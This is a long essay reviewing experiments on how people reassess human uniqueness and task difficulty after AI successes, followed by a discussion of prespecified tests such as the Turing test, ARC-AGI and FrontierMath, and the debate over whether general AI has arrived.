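The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the subject when AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players. In *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they recall that people often seemed defensive about the news and kept focusing on what AI couldn't yet do.

The researchers suspected that machine achievements threaten people's identity as humans. According to social identity theory, people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. People could point to language and reason to distinguish humans from animals. If machines have those abilities too, people who want humans to remain special need to point to something else.

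Santoro and Monin tested this with 5,111 people in five studies published in 2023. They began with a list of twenty human attributes, ten they thought people shared with AI and ten they thought only people had.

| Shared with AI | Distinctive to people |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humour |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
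| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognising faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

In the first study, 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were of each of the twenty attributes. They rated humans slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones.

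In the main test, half of about 800 people read an article titled "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the twenty attributes was to being human. The people who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctive attributes such as personality, morality and relationships.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that reading about machines that could handle logic and language would lead these readers to rate those shared attributes as less essential, but it didn't.

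The later experiments tested other explanations. People might react the same way to anything nonhuman that seems a bit like a person, or participants might have guessed what the researchers wanted and obliged. The effect still appeared, and in the last study merely mentioning advances in AI produced it. Simmons's article and Santoro and Monin's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology both give the direction of the change but not its size.

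Santoro and Monin called their finding the "AI effect", but it supports only part of the older idea with that name, which is that people discount a task once a machine has mastered it. Santoro and Monin looked for a similar drop in the importance people gave to logic and language, and didn't find one. Only the importance of the other attributes changed.

This could still move the goalposts. If someone rates logic and love as equally essential and then raises their rating of love, logic ranks second even though its own rating hasn't changed. That person could accept that a machine is good at logic and sincerely reply that logic was never the main thing. The conversations about AlphaGo that first caught the researchers' attention sound rather like this.

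There are two reasons to be cautious about the result. The question was about being human, and some traits, presumably including spirituality, can be essential to that without having much to do with intelligence. Several of the shared attributes were also already familiar in machines. Thermostats sense temperature and pocket calculators do computations, so if people ever downgraded these abilities, they might have done so long before either group read its article.

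The result doesn't establish that anyone felt threatened, because a comparison may bring distinguishing features to mind even without a threat. For example, someone who has just read about bats may be more likely to mention that birds have feathers.

The experiments took place before most people had heard of ChatGPT. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people who now use such tools every day would still react the same way. No direct replication seems to have appeared.

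The closest later study had a result that is hard to explain as simple defensiveness. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people to rate their own ability to act and to feel, and how unique each ability is to humans, before and after reading answers from a language model. A blog post about the paper, by the psychologist pilyoung, gives the sample as 133 people with an average age of 40. After reading the answers, participants rated their own abilities higher but considered both abilities less uniquely human.

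People protecting human uniqueness would hardly have given some of it up, as these participants did for both feeling and acting. The two studies are compatible because a trait, such as breathing, can be essential to people without being unique to them. But if everyone in the second study read the same kind of material, as the summaries suggest, some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice.

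### Identical work with different labels

*Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (Hedrih, 2023) describes four experiments that Kobe Millet and colleagues ran on art. Each participant compared two works, one labeled as made by a person and the other as made by AI. One label in each pair was false, because both works came from the same kind of maker.

| What people compared | Participants | Reaction to the work with the AI label |
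|---|---|---|
| Two pieces of music by AI | 206 Dutch students | Less awe, less creative |
| Two paintings by people | 298 UK residents | Less awe, less creative |
| Two paintings by AI | 404 UK residents | Less awe |
| Two art posters | 800 UK residents | Less awe, less creative, less wish to buy |

In the third experiment, participants also answered five questions about whether creativity is uniquely human. Only those who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human felt less awe at the painting with the AI label. In the fourth, the preference for human work was again stronger among people with this belief.

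This may be discounting to protect a belief about people, but the participants already held that belief when they arrived. Someone who has always thought that only people can be creative, and so finds an AI's painting uncreative, is applying an old standard consistently. Hedrih notes that the reason for the link remained unknown and that all the participants came from two rich Western countries.

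The method may also exaggerate the preference. When two works are of similar quality, a person who has to choose between them has little to go on except the label. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs*, Jacobs found that people favoured human art more when choosing between two works than when rating works on a numerical scale.

Valuing a machine's product less is different from discounting its capability. A shopper may pay more for a hand-knitted jumper than for an identical factory-made one because they care how it was made, and still agree that the machine knits perfectly well. Discounting the capability means deciding that knitting never took much skill, a judgement that also applies to human knitters.

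Similarly, someone who decides that chess is only calculation thinks less of Kasparov's chess as well as Deep Blue's. Millet's participants, by contrast, still admired the work they believed a person had made. To find out whether people had lost respect for painting itself, researchers would need ratings of human paintings from before AI could paint.

People may prefer human work partly because they think it took more effort. *Humans as Creativity Gatekeepers* (Magni, Park and Chao, 2023) reports four experiments with 2,039 people, in which an AI label lowered creativity ratings only some of the time. Participants consistently thought the AI had put in less effort, which helped explain the lower ratings when they occurred.

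People also apply this standard to one another. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports research by Scott Claessens and colleagues in which people thought less of someone who handed a task to AI, partly because the person had made no effort. They objected much more to using AI for social tasks than for writing code or organising a schedule, probably because effort is part of what makes a personal message valuable.

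If people admire the effort behind an achievement, a machine's victory at chess will impress them less than a grandmaster's, even if they think the two play equally well and haven't changed their minds about chess or intelligence. But this explanation applies equally to the first machine that wins and the hundredth, so it can't explain why someone would admire a capability in advance and dismiss it later.

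Dolan's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the penalty for creative writing proved very hard to remove in a long series of experiments that began in early 2023. Researchers tried telling participants what the AI could do, making it seem more human, and saying that a person had been involved. PsyPost's *Artificial confidence* reports that people who believed a joke, picture or poem came from AI were more confident that they could produce something better than were people who saw the same work with a human label. The difference was largest among those who thought AI had little talent for that kind of work.

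### What people do after seeing the label

Participants lose nothing by giving low ratings, so it helps to look at behaviour as well. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to help choose a slogan for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone judged the same three slogans. Half of the participants, chosen at random, read that a marketing professional had written them, and the other half read that "AI-powered marketing software" had.

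Participants rated how meaningful they found the task on a seven-point scale before and after they saw the slogans. At the end they could suggest their own slogan, which the researchers used as a measure of effort.

The AI label made the task seem slightly less meaningful, lowering ratings by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale. That is about 0.07 standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. The result was statistically significant only when Nikolova and colleagues combined the data from the two countries. In the Netherlands, people who thought a human had written the slogans rated the task 0.47 points less meaningful after doing it, so doing the task lowered ratings far more than the AI label did.

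The AI label had a larger effect on effort. About 26% of all participants suggested a slogan, and the label lowered the likelihood of suggesting one by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%. Nearly all of this drop came from the Dutch participants, whose rate fell by more than four points. The American rate fell by less than one point, and both that drop and the difference between the two countries could easily be due to chance.

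One weakness is that the labels differed in more than whether the author was human. "Professional" implies training and experience that "software" does not, so some participants may have been reacting to the missing expertise. Participants did rate the slogans lower when they were labeled as AI work, but the drop in meaning and effort concerned their own contribution. A person can see little point in adding to a machine's work without thinking that slogans are easy to write, and may even think they are hard.

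An earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson, which Nikolova and colleagues review, found a different pattern. All 654 American participants read the start of the same short story, written by the language model GPT-4. Those who thought ChatGPT had written it rated it less authentic, less creative and lower in literary merit than those who thought a person had. Yet they spent just as long reading it and were willing to pay just as much to find out how it ended. They also transcribed 19% more words in a typing task that followed, although only people who had chosen to continue took part.

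People can speak poorly of a machine's work and still treat it much as they would a person's. This may be true of some of the people who dismissed AI milestones, because nearly all the evidence of their dismissal is what they said, not how they acted.

### Loss of mystery

If Turing was right that people see less intelligence in something once they know its rules, they could lose interest in a machine's achievement even if pride played no part.

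The best-known evidence comes from the marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), who wrote a multiple-choice test of what people know about AI. Chiara Longoni explained the work in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025). The test had 25 questions in one version and 17 in another, and covered subjects such as how algorithms work and what ethical safeguards they need. The researchers compared people's scores with their willingness to use AI or to hand it a task they could do themselves.

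The people who knew the least about AI were the most willing to use it. Longoni and her co-authors, the business managers they polled and the language models they queried had all predicted the opposite, so the researchers repeated the study several times. The result held for students, members of online panels and people in particular occupations.

The researchers also compared countries. They measured AI talent using one organisation's figures on AI-related jobs, skills and education, and interest in AI products using another organisation's surveys. Countries with less AI talent tended to show more interest, even after the researchers adjusted for national income and education.

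Longoni's explanation is that a song or poem written by a program seems magical to people who don't know how the program wrote it. She says she has felt this herself.

The studies Longoni described compare people who already differed in how much they knew about AI, so they don't show that a person's attitude cools as learning how AI works removes the magic. People who know a lot about AI have probably also seen it fail more often, and that alone could make them reluctant to use it. Willingness to use a machine is also a poor measure of how intelligent someone thinks it is. Most people will happily use a calculator without thinking it has a mind, and an expert may refuse to use a chatbot because it seems too capable.

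*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025) came closer to a real test. It varied whether a news story described language models in humanlike terms or as computation. The description made no difference to the mental capacities that the 529 participants credited the models with. They rated ChatGPT's capacity to think above that of infants, animals and robots, but below that of adults. They rated its capacity to feel below that of everything except robots.

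A metaphor in a news story does little to remove mystery, because readers don't learn how a chatbot chooses its next word from seeing it called "computational". A better experiment would teach half the participants how a program works, check that they understood, and then ask all the participants how intelligent it is. Until someone does this, loss of mystery is a plausible explanation with little evidence to support it.

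### Judging machines by what people find hard

An account of why people discount a milestone must also explain why it impressed them in the first place. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) proposes that people judge an AI as they would judge another person, by assuming that what is hard for people is hard for the AI. This explanation doesn't require any special feelings about machines.

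Judging ability from the problems someone solves works well for people. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak. In this invented example, strong students solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 70% and 10%. Some answers therefore reveal much more about the student's ability than others.

| What the student does | Chance that the student is strong |
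|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60 ÷ (60 + 10) = 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 95 ÷ (95 + 70) = 58% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40 ÷ (40 + 90) = 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 5 ÷ (5 + 30) = 14% |

Success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one are the most informative results. The teacher's reasoning depends on the assumption that problems hard for one student are hard for the others too.

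Dreyfuss and Raux showed that problems people find easier are not always easier for AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test and measured the difficulty of each by the share of people who got it wrong. The version of ChatGPT they tested answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. But it did no better on the problems people found easy than on the ones they found hard.

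In another experiment, 222 people were paid to predict accurately how a randomly chosen person would do on a problem, and 911 others were paid to predict how ChatGPT would do. When the share of people who failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, participants lowered their estimate of success by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They made some allowance for ChatGPT being a machine, but the correct adjustment for it was close to zero.

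Next, participants saw ChatGPT's result on a different problem and could revise their prediction. They raised it more when ChatGPT had solved a problem that people find hard, and lowered it more when it had failed one that people find easy, as the teacher would.

In another experiment, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. Humans succeeded on 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each kind. The best strategy was therefore to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI.

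Some participants dealt with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers. Even after 60 rounds, 34% of them chose to give it everything, and 55% found the best plan. When the same AI appeared as a "black box" with no human touches, only 15% gave it everything and 73% found the best plan. The humanlike presentation seems to have encouraged people to judge the AI by human standards.

Failures can mislead people too. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents real mistakes by a parenting chatbot. If someone asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat and advice on baby food are equally useless, but the first is a more understandable mistake. Of the people who saw understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Among those who saw strange ones, 39% did, although the chatbot was accurate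 most of the time.

This could explain why champion-level chess looked like general intelligence. Hardly anyone can play like a grandmaster, so a machine that beats the world champion has done the equivalent of solving the hardest problem. People who accepted the premises of the argument from chess may have applied to a machine an inference that is sensible for people.

The same reasoning could explain why people later dismiss an achievement. Suppose the teacher in the example sees a student solve a hard problem and then fail an easy one. The first result raises the chance that the student is strong from 50% to 86%, and the second brings it back to 50%. Similarly, an observer in 1997 who was impressed by Deep Blue's victory might have taken back most of the credit after learning how little else it could do. In both judgements, the observer's mistake was to put people and machines on one scale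 of ability.

This extrapolates from school mathematics to championship chess, and from the 2020s to the 1990s. There is also evidence that people don't generalise from every success. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which people used a language model's ability in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. So a chess victory would suggest general intelligence mainly to someone who already thought that chess and other kinds of thinking drew on the same ability.

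### Machines that lower people's view of people

*AI-induced dehumanization* (Kim and McGill, 2024) found that a more humanlike machine can make people insist less on how special humans are. People therefore do not always respond to capable machines by defending human specialness.

In the first study, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour (running and jumping over obstacles). Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. Participants then considered three ways of treating workers: replacing their meals with shakes, housing them in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their movements with a wristband. Those who had seen the robot dance were more willing to support these ideas, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale against 2.64 for the parkour group, a difference of 0.38 standard deviations.

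Kim and McGill's explanation is that people who see a humanlike mind in a robot start to put robots and people in the same category. They still think the robot has less of a mind than a person, so including it lowers their view of people in general.

If this explanation is right, people who see a robot that is obviously unlike a person should contrast the two instead, and think more highly of humans. The second study tested this by telling some of its 451 participants that the robot could also see in infrared and X-rays. Participants rated how much people in general lack human qualities such as depth and self-restraint.

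| Description of the robot | After watching it dance | After watching it do parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary abilities | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Superhuman vision as well | 2.83 | 3.16 |

Higher numbers mean a lower view of people. The dancing robot lowered participants' view of people when it seemed comparable to a person and raised it when it didn't. A threat to human pride doesn't seem to explain this difference, since the superhuman robot should have been at least as threatening. Kim and McGill also asked participants how threatened they felt by the robot, and controlling for their answers made no real difference to the result.

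The third study is the most relevant to chess, because it tested reactions to machine thinking and machine feeling separately. The 651 participants read about a therapy program that responded to emotions, a program that made difficult medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarised survey answers. Only the therapy program lowered their view of people, averaging 3.12 against the simple program's 2.86. The diagnosis program's average of 2.92 did not differ significantly from the simple program's.

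A machine that is only clever therefore does not seem to change people's view of humanity. This agrees with Santoro and Monin, whose participants still rated logic as essential to being human after reading about machines that had it. The findings differ on emotion, which Santoro and Monin's participants treated as what set people apart. That distinction may hold only while machines seem to have no emotions.

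A fourth study gave 280 people a real choice. Some first read that AI had become very good at understanding emotions, and others read that it was still bad at this. On a scale from 0 (an object) to 100 (a fully developed human), the first group rated a random stranger 78 on average and the second group 83. Everyone then read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card, which they had a chance to win. In the first group, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% in the second.

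These are modest effects from short online surveys, and a dance differs from an obstacle course in several ways. People may also choose an Amazon voucher for reasons unrelated to Amazon's workers. Still, several studies with different materials gave similar results, and most claims about the AI effect lack that kind of support.

Capraro (2026) argues in *LLMorphism* that chatbots may encourage a related error. People who find that a language model can talk like a human may conclude that humans think like language models. Capraro reports no experiment. This error is almost the reverse of defending human uniqueness, but it is another way a machine's success could change what people believe about themselves.

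### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have tested the classical AI effect directly, by asking people how much intelligence a task requires, waiting for a machine to master it, and asking the same people again. Jacobs and colleagues questioned people before and after, but about minds rather than tasks. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals about how people make sense of AI, held in 2021 and 2023, before and after public interest in AI took off. The study didn't collect ratings of how much intelligence particular tasks need.

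A proper study would need to include some tasks that machines still hadn't mastered by the end of it, because opinions drift for many reasons. It should also ask people in advance what they would conclude if the machine succeeded and if it failed. Researchers could then apply the test for bias to each person's answers.

A quicker version would use a board game that most people have never connected with computers. Researchers would tell half the participants, truthfully, that a program plays it better than any person, then ask all the participants how much intelligence the game takes. Of those told about the program, some could also hear that it searches billions of positions, and others that it learned by playing against itself. If ratings fell mainly among people who heard about the search, those people would probably be correcting their view of the game. If ratings fell equally in both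 of these groups, it would look more like a reaction to machines in general. Some of that fall could still be reasonable, since any machine's success is a little evidence that the game takes less intelligence than people thought.

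## Tests fixed in advance and how they were judged once passed

The missing experiment would record people's standards before a machine met them. A few people have recorded their own by offering a prize, making a bet or publishing a test with a pass mark. If they later reject a machine that passes, anyone can compare the rejection with what they originally wrote.

A test fixed in advance can still be a bad one. A machine may pass by a shortcut that the test's designers didn't foresee, and they are then right to look for a better test. But they have more to explain if they had promised that a pass would settle the question than if they had warned that it would prove little.

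### The Turing test

Turing proposed conversation as a test partly because his critics weren't satisfied with chess. Gonçalves writes that Turing accepted chess as a first test until 1949, when critics dismissed it as bound by rules. Two of them, Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, wanted a machine to master language instead. Critics were discounting chess as a test 48 years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and before any computer could play the game.

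In the test Turing described in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the human. He predicted that in about fifty years a machine would fool an average judge 30% of the time after five minutes. He also expected that by then people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

Hugh Loebner, a businessman, turned the test into an annual contest in 1991. The most humanlike program each year won a small prize, even if it fooled nobody. Loebner also offered larger prizes for a program that judges couldn't tell from a person, but nobody ever won them. PC Therapist, a chatbot in the style of ELIZA, won the first three contests.

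Many experts had rejected the contest, or the test itself, long before a machine passed. In 1995 Marvin Minsky urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize" and spare everyone the annual publicity. He was objecting to the contest, since he had praised Turing's paper in 1967. Also in 1995, Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in a talk called "The Turing Test Considered Harmful" that the test was circular because it defined human conversational ability only as whatever passes it. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had published objections to the test in the early 1980s.

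Language models made the test practical. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), Jones and Bergen had people talk online to one partner at a time, either a human or a machine. With the best instructions they tried, GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its conversations, compared with 66% for real people. This version was easier for the machine than Turing's because judges had no human alongside it for comparison.

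In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used Turing's arrangement. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 usable games. If judges can't tell the two apart, they should choose the AI as the human about half the time. The table shows how often they chose the AI.

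| AI system | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, basic instructions | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic instructions | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic instructions | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 did better than pass, because judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. A low pass mark can be misleading, since ELIZA, a program from 1966, came fairly close to the 30% in Turing's prediction, partly because some judges thought it was too rude to be an AI.

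The instructions told GPT-4.5 to play a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who liked video games, keep most replies under five words, never end a sentence with a full stop and not pretend to know much. Jones and Bergen chose these instructions after trying five sets on seven models. According to Gonçalves, Turing had excluded machines built specifically to pass. In 1951 Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's education so that it produced a planned result. GPT-4.5 learned language for general purposes, so it isn't the kind of machine he excluded. But it needed the instructions to pass, and a strict reader of Turing could object to that.

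The judges' questions had also changed. In 1950 Turing imagined judges setting sums and chess problems, but in 2025 they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Judges who took a gap in someone's knowledge as a sign that they were human were among the most accurate. The standard was never completely fixed, because judges' ideas of what a human sounds like can change even when the written rules of a Turing test stay the same.

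Jones and Bergen accepted the result as a pass but described the test as one of humanlikeness, not directly of intelligence. They had already written in 2023, before this result, that intelligence, narrowly understood, isn't enough to pass.

Gonçalves defended the test in November 2025, after machines had passed it. He argues that Turing meant it mainly as a thought experiment and that many of the usual criticisms really apply to contests like Loebner's. He also asks who would have claimed, before machines mastered language, that learning and using it takes no intelligence. This is a good question for anyone who now says so, but it is less of a challenge to Hayes and Ford, whose criticism of the test didn't depend on conversation being easy.

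### A bet and a forecasting question

One of the best-known bets on AI requires much more than a five-minute chat. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) set out the rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doubted that any machine would pass by 2029. They staked $20,000, which will go to charity. Each judge conducts eight hours of interviews, and the machine has to fool two of the three judges.

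In 2014 the organisers of a Turing test in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine and fooled about a third of the judges in five-minute conversations. The Daily Dot pointed out that this was nowhere near enough to win Kurzweil's bet. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil agreed, even though a pass would have favoured him. He found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript and predicted a long period of dubious claims.

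GPT-4.5's result doesn't settle the bet either, because nobody knows whether the teenage persona it adopted would have passed as human through eight hours of questioning. In October 2025, forecasters on the site Metaculus put the probability of an AI passing under the bet's rules before 2030 at 85% (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*).

Metaculus also has a question about when the first "weakly general AI" will appear. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* lists its four requirements, which a typical college-educated person should be able to meet:

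- pass a Turing test hard enough to win Loebner's silver prize
- score at least 90% on a Winograd schema test
- score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play

A Winograd schema is a sentence that takes everyday knowledge to interpret. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader must work out that "it" means the trophy. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* explains that the test's designers wanted to defeat programs that relied on statistics from large collections of text, but such programs did far better than expected. Critics can therefore discount a pass for a reason the designers gave beforehand. But the designers might also have underestimated how much understanding a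 program can get from text.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four requirements as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Only the video game was left, although *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) had expected the Turing test to be the hardest requirement because its judges actively try to catch the machine out.

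Mollick's list credits three different models, but the question, as quoted in notes by the designer Andy Matuschak, requires a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. A newer model could almost certainly do the work of all three. But forecasters agreed to judge one system on all four tasks, and counting each task as finished when any model manages it makes the question easier.

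### ARC-AGI

In the first two versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Version | Released | What it was meant to measure | Early score | Later score |
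|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Finding a new rule from a few examples | About 20% (2020 contest) | 53.5% (2024 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with longer chains of reasoning | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, finding a goal and planning | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

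*ARC-AGI-2*, a paper by Chollet and colleagues, reports the May 2025 score. The November 2026 scores are from ARC Prize, which runs the tests, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The last of these scores depends on how the tester connects the model to the games, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

"Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that people have finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them finished it (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The earlier versions used similar standards. Two people tested the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, scored 97% and 98%, and solved all of them between them (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

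The score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on efficiency. If an AI needs twice as many moves as the human baseline to finish a level, it gets (1/2)², or 25%, for that level. It gets zero for any level it doesn't finish. An AI that scores 100% has therefore probably done better than most of the people who tried the games.

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 set the pass mark in advance. An AI beats the test when it matches human efficiency, on average, on private games it has never seen. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. With that setup, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described this result as matching and surpassing human parity. The designers also admitted that they had wrongly expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could finish the games. Once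 a model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person.

ARC Prize changed one rule after launch in a way that helped the models. Official scores were originally supposed to come from models without a harness, meaning extra software that helps a model play. ARC Prize now reports two official scores, one with a minimal harness that lets a model keep its own notes, and one with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the minimal harness. The original ban was mainly meant to stop people from building in strategies for these particular games. Preserving a model's reasoning doesn't do that, so the change seems fair, but it matters when comparing 0.5% with 99.9%.

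ARC Prize accepted GPT-6 Astra's score but not that the model was general AI, noting that it had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof. The technical report from the spring supports this, describing the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target" that would require new versions as AI improved. The report defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which no single set of puzzles could establish.

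The timing also supports the designers. They ran a contest on an early version of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, when models still did badly on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 itself looks more like a reaction, because it came out three months after OpenAI's o3 had its breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1. But the designers had tested the new puzzles on more than 400 people in sessions held months apart, so they had probably started before they saw o3's score.

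They also had a technical reason for giving up grid puzzles. When they tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, it referred to colours by ARC's code numbers, though its instructions didn't mention ARC or the code. They concluded that ARC data was well represented in its training. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles to train a model on, one of the shortcuts Chollet described in 2019.

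ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. This would be a bigger change than the earlier ones, because the series has always used tasks that ordinary people can do, and most people have never made an original discovery or redesigned their own minds. An AI's failure on such a test would be little evidence of whether it had reached the human level.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

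FrontierMath, a set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, never had that restriction. Professional mathematicians wrote the 50 problems of its hardest level, Tier 4, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* estimates that each can take an expert weeks to solve. In July 2025, soon after the launch, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a top score of 6.3%, with most leading models at zero. The record then rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro and 38% with GPT-5.4 Pro.

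Epoch AI revised the test in June 2026 because many problems contained errors. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, which left 43. Two of those are public, so models are scored on the other 41. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (40 of 41). That month, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared Tier 4 saturated.

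OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which raises an obvious suspicion of cheating. Epoch AI withholds some problems from OpenAI to check for this. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. With so few problems, the difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what cheating would produce.

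Epoch didn't dispute the result or decide that the problems had been easy. It had already begun collecting problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *AI in math* dates the first collection to January 2026, months before Tier 4 was passed. On 1 September Epoch announced a second, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, chose 68 of the most interesting and apparently difficult open questions associated with Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and four other models solved none.

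An open problem has no published solution to memorise, and solving one is useful in itself. Bloom had objected to earlier claims based on Erdős problems because many of the ones AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But he called AI's solutions to three famous ones, including the unit distance problem, a "watershed moment". Any solution to a problem on Bloom's list should be good enough for a leading journal. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge in advance that even a famous problem might turn out to need only a small trick, a complaint critics could make about a future solution.

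### Whether general AI is already here

No test has settled whether present models are general AI. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks concluded that these models are. Their best argument, in Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, is that we should ask no more of a machine than of a person. We credit people with general intelligence after a conversation or two, even though nobody is an expert in everything and people misremember things and make confident mistakes.

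Chen and his colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at an olympiad and doctoral-level problems in several subjects. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. In February they thought models had reached the first two. Seven months later, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, so the third level no longer looks far off.

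Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus give the strongest reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that optimists have weakened the term until high test scores are enough. They also argue that very different processes can produce similar answers. In one comparison, people and language models often gave news sources the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models' answers stayed confident.

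Some of their evidence is less convincing now. They played down AI's mathematical results as isolated successes on problems that were sometimes merely obscure, but that description doesn't fit the unit distance problem or Navier–Stokes. Their point about reliability has held up better. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 70 minutes at 80%. It also describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on the rent and lost $62,000 in four months.

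Philosophers raised a different objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a big enough table of questions and answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent, an argument much like one Block had made in 1981. Maudlin considers a good answer from a person better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a computer, because we know the person has a human brain. This position is consistent, but it is an objection to calling a machine intelligent, and general AI depends only on what a machine can do.

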